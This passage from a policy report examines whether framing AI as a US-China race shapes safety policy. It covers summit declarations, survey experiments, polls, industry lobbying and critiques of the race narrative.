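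Britain's plan makes 50 recommendations, including a twentyfold increase in public computing power by 2030, and warns that the country risks falling behind the United States and China. It treats the national testing institute as an asset to keep but puts no duty on developers. The Labour government had said in July 2024 that it would legislate for the companies building the most powerful models, but it had introduced no such bill by the plan's first anniversary. This may be because ministers feared falling behind, or because they wanted American investment and did not want to quarrel with Washington over rules for American companies. The plan does not show which reason mattered more.

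### What governments sign together

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The Paris meeting in February 2025 was called an "action" summit, and the New Delhi meeting a year later was called an "impact" summit.

In his speech in Paris, Vice President JD Vance shifted the subject from safety to opportunity, saying that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He told European governments that excessive regulation could kill the industry and warned them against partnerships with authoritarian regimes, without naming China. About 60 countries, including China, signed the closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not.

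The statement that the United States refused to sign contained no thresholds, tests or inspections, so a country could sign it without giving up anything in the race. The refusal therefore doesn't show that the United States rejected safety. Britain also refused, but its complaint was nearly the opposite of Vance's. Its government thought the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did too little about national security. Counting signatures would miss this difference between the two allies.

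The United States did join the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, along with Britain, China and dozens of others. The American delegation had promoted "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), and the declaration suited that position. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, contrasts Bletchley's heavy focus on safety with New Delhi's support for "industry-led voluntary measures". Neither the Paris text nor the New Delhi one requires developers to do anything, and Washington seems to have chosen between them based on their wording.

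Seven months later the G20, the group of large economies, produced texts still closer to American policy. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), issued in North Carolina on 2 September, opens with productivity, competitiveness and reindustrialisation. All the members, including China and Russia, also endorsed the Carolina Principles, a non-binding American-backed framework. The principles advise governments to regulate AI sector by sector, work closely with industry and avoid creating new regulators. Leaders are due to adopt them formally in Florida in December.

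Concern about relative position makes it easier for states to agree to this kind of mutual limit on safety rules. If no country adds a regulator, none falls behind by having one, and the agreement requires no inspections. But states may not observe it. The European Commission had gained the power to fine AI developers one month before France, Germany and Italy endorsed the advice, and China announced faster AI legislation two months after they did.

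## Does the framing cause the choice?

American officials talk more about winning an AI race than officials elsewhere, and they have accepted fewer binding safety rules than European officials. Talking about AI as a race may make them less willing to accept such rules. If this explanation, which this report calls the framing account, is right, two governments in the same position would accept different measures if only one of them thought of AI as a contest.

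On the rivalry account, the United States and China really are rivals, and a lead in AI would help either one against the other. Officials talk about a race and refuse costly measures for that reason, so changing how they talk would change little. On the justification account, people who oppose a safety measure for other reasons, such as its cost to their company, bring up China because that argument persuades people. They would find another argument if the rivalry ended.

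The three accounts predict different results:

| What happens | Framing account | Rivalry account | Justification account |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Officials get the same facts, but only some hear them described as a race** | Those officials accept fewer measures | Both groups decide alike | Both groups decide alike |
| **The rival becomes more threatening, but leaders talk as before** | No change | Leaders accept fewer measures | No change |
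| **The people making the argument acquire a different interest** | No change | No change | They use the race to argue for a different policy |

The accounts can also be true together, since a company has reason to pay for an argument about China only if it expects someone to believe it.

### The 2018 experiment

The most direct test is now eight years old. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report an experiment on 2,000 American adults, whom the survey firm YouGov questioned in June 2018. Everyone read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" between the United States and China was beginning. Zhang and Dafoe then divided the respondents at random into four groups:

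- The control group read nothing more.
- The nationalism group read that some American leaders wanted much more investment to stay ahead of China, and that a leaked memo had compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
- The war-risks group read that both countries might rush out military AI they could not understand or control. Elon Musk's warning that competition for AI superiority was the likeliest cause of a third world war followed.
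- The common-humanity group read the same warning about military AI, followed by the physicist Stephen Hawking's view that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation but could also do good.

All four groups then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this worsened the race. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if it had to give up some advantages. These are the shares who agreed or disagreed, strongly or somewhat:

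| Group | More military AI: agree | More military AI: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Control** | 49.4% | 13.8% | 48.5% | 15.7% |
| **Nationalism** | 47.8% | 17.0% | 45.9% | 18.5% |
| **War risks** | 46.1% | 19.8% | 50.3% | 15.7% |
| **Common humanity** | 49.7% | 12.9% | 51.2% | 15.2% |

Only the war-risks message had a clear effect, and only on views about military investment. Agreement fell by about three percentage points and disagreement rose by six, and Zhang and Dafoe call the decrease slight in their summary. They also write that the message lowered agreement by 27 percent. They do not specify what this is a percentage of, but it is probably a proportional fall in the average answer. On their scale from −2 to 2, the average fell from 0.62 to 0.43, or by about 31 percent, excluding people who answered "don't know".

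Even this effect is doubtful. The war-risks and common-humanity groups read an identical paragraph about accidents and escalation and differed only in the quotation that followed, yet the common-humanity group answered almost exactly like the control group. Musk's remark about a world war may explain the difference, but so may chance. Three messages and two statements give six comparisons. If no message had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 26 percent chance that at least one looked significant at the 5 percent level.

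The nationalism message had no clear effect, but this is only weak evidence against the framing account. The control group had also read about an arms race, so the experiment tested only the effect of adding more race framing. The groups were also too small to reliably detect a modest effect, since sampling error alone can produce a six-point difference between two groups of about 500. The nationalism group was 2.6 points less willing to cooperate than the control group, which could be chance or a small real effect.

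Respondents did not see racing and cooperating as opposites. Those who wanted more military AI were about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation with China (the correlation between the two answers was −0.05).

Respondents' views also did not match the real gap between the countries. At a leading AI conference in 2017, 34 percent of presenters worked at American institutions and 23 percent at Chinese ones, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Yet 53 percent of the people Zhang and Dafoe asked about China rated its AI research above average or the best in the world, compared with 46 percent of those asked about the United States.

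### Weapons that others are already building

Experiments on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human control, show clearer effects. *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Horowitz, 2016) describes one in which Americans became more supportive when told that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. According to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz said in a later lecture that support also rose, and moral qualms suddenly went away, when people heard that America's adversaries were already developing the weapons.

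The political scientist Charli Carpenter objected in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that Horowitz had tested only scenarios that favoured the weapons, and had not asked what people would think if the weapons malfunctioned or killed civilians. Among those who heard no scenario, 48 percent opposed the weapons and 38 percent supported them, and she considered these figures a better guide to public opinion. Horowitz replied that Carpenter's own earlier survey had already established that people opposed the weapons, and that he wanted to know whether they still would after hearing a good argument for them.

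They were largely answering different questions, and Carpenter's objection applies to any experiment on talk of an AI race. A researcher can show that an argument sways people who hear nothing else for five minutes, but in a real debate they would also hear rebuttals.

*AI on the Battlefield*, a 2025 study of 2,500 Americans, is more useful here because it covers both building weapons and limiting them. Learning that rivals were already developing lethal autonomous weapons made people more supportive of these weapons, but competition from other countries did not affect support for global cooperation to limit military AI. As the conditional claim predicts, rivalry made people less willing to hold back alone but no less willing to accept a limit that binds everyone.

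Learning that allies were developing the weapons also raised support, which fear of a rival can't explain. People may take what other countries do as a sign that a weapon is useful or acceptable.

Information about harm also changes opinions. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons* summarises an experiment that Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Support for autonomous weapons changed when people read about the risk of hitting the wrong targets. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

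Two informal online experiments with about 40 people each found no significant change in attitudes to international cooperation on AI, but they were far too small to show that framing has no effect. With 20 people in each of two groups, a study has at least an 80 percent chance or so of detecting an effect only if the effect is 0.9 standard deviations or more, which is very large for a short text.

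#### Testing officials

The participants in all these experiments were members of the public, but a small number of officials decide whether to accept a treaty. Much less is known about how those officials respond to framing. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports that 64 percent of local officials surveyed in 2022 and 2023 agreed that government should regulate AI, but these officials run towns and counties and have no say over an agreement with China. The participants in the RAND exercises by Predd and colleagues were more like the officials who would decide, but the researchers did not assign beliefs about the race at random.

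A proper experiment would give national security officials the same briefing on a safety measure, such as a 30-day test for new models, but describe the measure to half of them in terms of the American lead. The experiment would need about 400 officials in each group to have a good chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point difference in acceptance. Recruiting that many would be hard, and the officials would probably guess the purpose.

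### What people choose when they can't have both

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 37 percent of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of American leadership at 10 out of 10, and 38 percent rated their concern about Chinese leadership at 10. RAND concluded that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a race for dominance.

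But those two questions did not ask respondents to give anything up for leadership, so they don't show whether respondents wanted something else more. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that respondents in the same research were also asked who should oversee the most powerful AI systems. They preferred multinational and public-private partnerships to the other options, which included the American government and private companies.

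*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most of 2,702 registered voters polled in April 2026 preferred stricter AI rules even if these might give China the lead. More Republicans supported the rules than opposed them. A year earlier, the same polling firm had found that most voters wanted to keep the American lead and slow China down, so voters care about both but tend to put safety first. TIME reported a similar poll in 2024, so this preference predates the AI failures of summer 2026.

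Some of the other polls have sponsors with an interest in the answer. A coalition of artists' groups commissioned the poll described in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) while campaigning to protect copyright from AI companies. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, 1,007 likely voters chose mandatory safety standards over every alternative offered. The respondents came from opt-in online panels (AI Policy Institute, *AI Safety Majority Report*, 2026), though the institute weighted the results to match the electorate.

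Wording matters as well as sponsorship. "Guardrails" sound sensible to almost everyone, and a question about a specific loss, such as a Chinese cyberattack that American systems could not stop, might get a different answer. Still, polls with different sponsors and wording point the same way.

An academic experiment supports them. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of proposals for regulating AI, with features that varied at random. People chose proposals that put safety first about 56 percent of the time and those that put innovation first about 44 percent. Respondents in the United States had one of the strongest preferences for safety, while the preference in China was too weak to distinguish from chance.

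Differences between countries give the rivalry account some support. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules to national ones. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Lundgren and Tallberg cite research finding that public opinion on trade and the environment also reflects a country's competitive position. But large, powerful countries may dislike outside rules on most subjects, including ones where they have no rival.

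Li (2025), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, ran parallel surveys in the United States and China, and in both countries people trusted their own government most on AI and the rival's least. They would therefore set a fairly low value for *p*, the chance that the rival complies, in the expression *p* × *r* − *c*. People who supported international cooperation trusted even the rival more, though it is unclear whether the trust or the support came first.

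Governments negotiate treaties, and they can ignore the public's preferences if voters care more about something else. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* quotes Dan Cassino, who runs a university poll in New Jersey, as saying he had not seen candidates "running hard" on AI safety before the 2026 midterm elections. He expected AI to matter to voters mainly through energy prices. Officials may also think differently from the public. In Lundgren and Tallberg's data, people with high incomes, good educations and professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than everyone else.

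These polls are evidence against the idea that race talk changes policy by persuading voters. After years of hearing about a race with China, most American voters still choose safety when pollsters make them choose. If the framing changes policy, it probably does so through officials and legislators.

### Who makes the argument, and for what

Companies have told those officials about the Chinese threat for most of a decade. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 investigation by the AI policy news site Transformer, collects examples. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about a privacy scandal at Facebook, he warned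 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House mentioned China more than 30 times, including in its request for looser copyright rules on training data.

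The justification account explains these cases well. A company that wants to train its models on other people's books without paying would want to do so even if China had no AI industry. Transformer discloses connections of its own. Its main funder also supported research groups that helped shape American chip restrictions, and the reporter drew on a paper she had written with critics of the race story.

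Evidence about who paid for an argument shows a motive, but doesn't show that it worked. California's legislature passed SB 1047 despite the campaign. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed it, and the main reason he gave was that it covered only the largest models, regardless of how they were used.

Legislators cite the AI race to argue for policies that have little in common. Roll Call found Republicans citing it in support of coal power and of a bill to waive environmental rules for mineral refineries. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited it in opposing the Trump administration's decision to allow some AI chips into China. Blake Moore, a Republican, worried that "we just keep saying it" without having a strategy.

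The dispute over chips is the clearest example. Nvidia, which sells the chips, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world, while Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese developers who want to buy them, argues that America wins by withholding them. Each position suits the company's interests, though both companies may be sincere. They agree that there is a race but favor different policies, which is hard to explain if the framing alone determines what people accept.

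Commercial interest doesn't explain everything either. In May 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, proposed a worldwide system for governing AI that could include China, according to Axios. And some officials who make the race argument have no AI to sell. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who ordered the armed forces to adopt AI in a range of systems, said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment. Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote this in *The AI Race Isn't Real* as an example of how race thinking affects decisions. Hegseth comes close to explaining in public why he will accept less safety, though he might have wanted faster adoption anyway.

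"Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer. If she is right, the justification account depends partly on the framing account, because invoking China must persuade people who were not already convinced.

### When the talk and the policy changed

The timing of policy changes also gives some evidence. In their platform of July 2024, Republicans promised to repeal Joe Biden's order on AI, complaining that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks then said R1 proved Trump right, because it showed how competitive the race was. R1 may have strengthened the case for repeal, but it can't have caused a decision made months earlier.

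Biden's record fits poorly with the simplest account of how framing affects policy. Transformer describes his senior officials as preoccupied with keeping China from reaching advanced AI first, yet his order imposed a modest alignment tax by requiring developers to report on safety. Trump's officials also kept talking about dominance in 2026 while they added voluntary tests and outside audits, and the September agreement with China came during the same contest.

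The rivalry account does not easily explain how fast US policy changed. China Focus describes Washington moving within a year from shared management of AI's risks to a contest over whose technology the world would use. China's abilities grew in that time, but probably not enough to cause such a reversal. A new president had taken office, with different advisers, donors and beliefs about regulation, so the change could support either of the other accounts.

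Race talk may therefore have the most influence on officials who are close to undecided. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, raising the perceived winner's advantage *W* from 0.7 to 0.9 changes the decision of an official who puts the cost of catastrophe, *C*, at 1. At either value of *W*, an official who puts *C* at 3 joins a mutual pause and one who puts it at 0.5 refuses.

American rhetoric can also affect which safety measures China accepts. Samm Sacks was at a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one anecdote, but it illustrates how the framing could reduce cooperation without changing American views.

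Some agreements are missing for institutional reasons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has an institution with both the skills to test models and authority over national security and diplomacy. Even if the two governments trusted each other completely, they would still have to decide who should represent them in talks.

### Is there a race at all?

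Critics of the framing also argue that it is inaccurate. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who co-wrote the paper behind Transformer's investigation, calls the story of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction", but he thinks it could become true if enough people act on it. Law professors Arbel and Tokson call such a belief a "hyperstition" and argue that it creates a security dilemma.

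Arbel and Tokson also argue that a race needs a finish line, and that AI has none. The space race ended when Americans walked on the Moon, but a country that builds a better AI model leads only until the next one. Being first can even help a rival. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later.

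They accept that leads in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, because these depend on factories and on skills that are hard to copy. AI also depends on chips, so this exception may apply to more of the AI contest than they suggest.

The United States and China may also have different goals. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology and are not aiming for AGI (Chan 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). Transformer adds that China's AI Plus policy never mentions AGI and that Beijing has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, as a serious state effort to build AGI would require. But the heads of several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, and a government can change its goals faster than its rival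 can respond.

These are good arguments against the idea that both governments are racing towards one finish line and that the winner will rule the world, but they do much less to show that there is no rivalry. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that "the competition itself is real", even though people use it to justify policies that Congress should judge separately. Stephan Lang, a former American diplomat, argued in the same article that leading in AI is essential to American interests and that exporting American systems could help spread American values. Anthropic maintains that a large American lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety, though the company would benefit commercially from the chip controls it recommends.

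Arbel and Tokson think an American lead is worth having, but they object to treating it as a reason to skip the cost-benefit analysis that governments apply to drugs, cars and power stations. Changing the vocabulary would not be enough to restore that analysis. According to *AI Technologies and International Relations*, some scholars prefer the terms "AI competition" or "security competition" but analyze the subject in much the same way.

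If China is not trying to build superintelligence, the United States has less to fear from slowing down, but a mutual ban becomes harder to justify in relative terms. China would be giving up something it had not planned to do, so *r*, the ground it loses, would be close to zero. An American official who cared only about relative position would see the United States making all the concessions. The ban would appeal more to an official who cared mainly about the danger, because China could easily sign it and would have little reason to break it.
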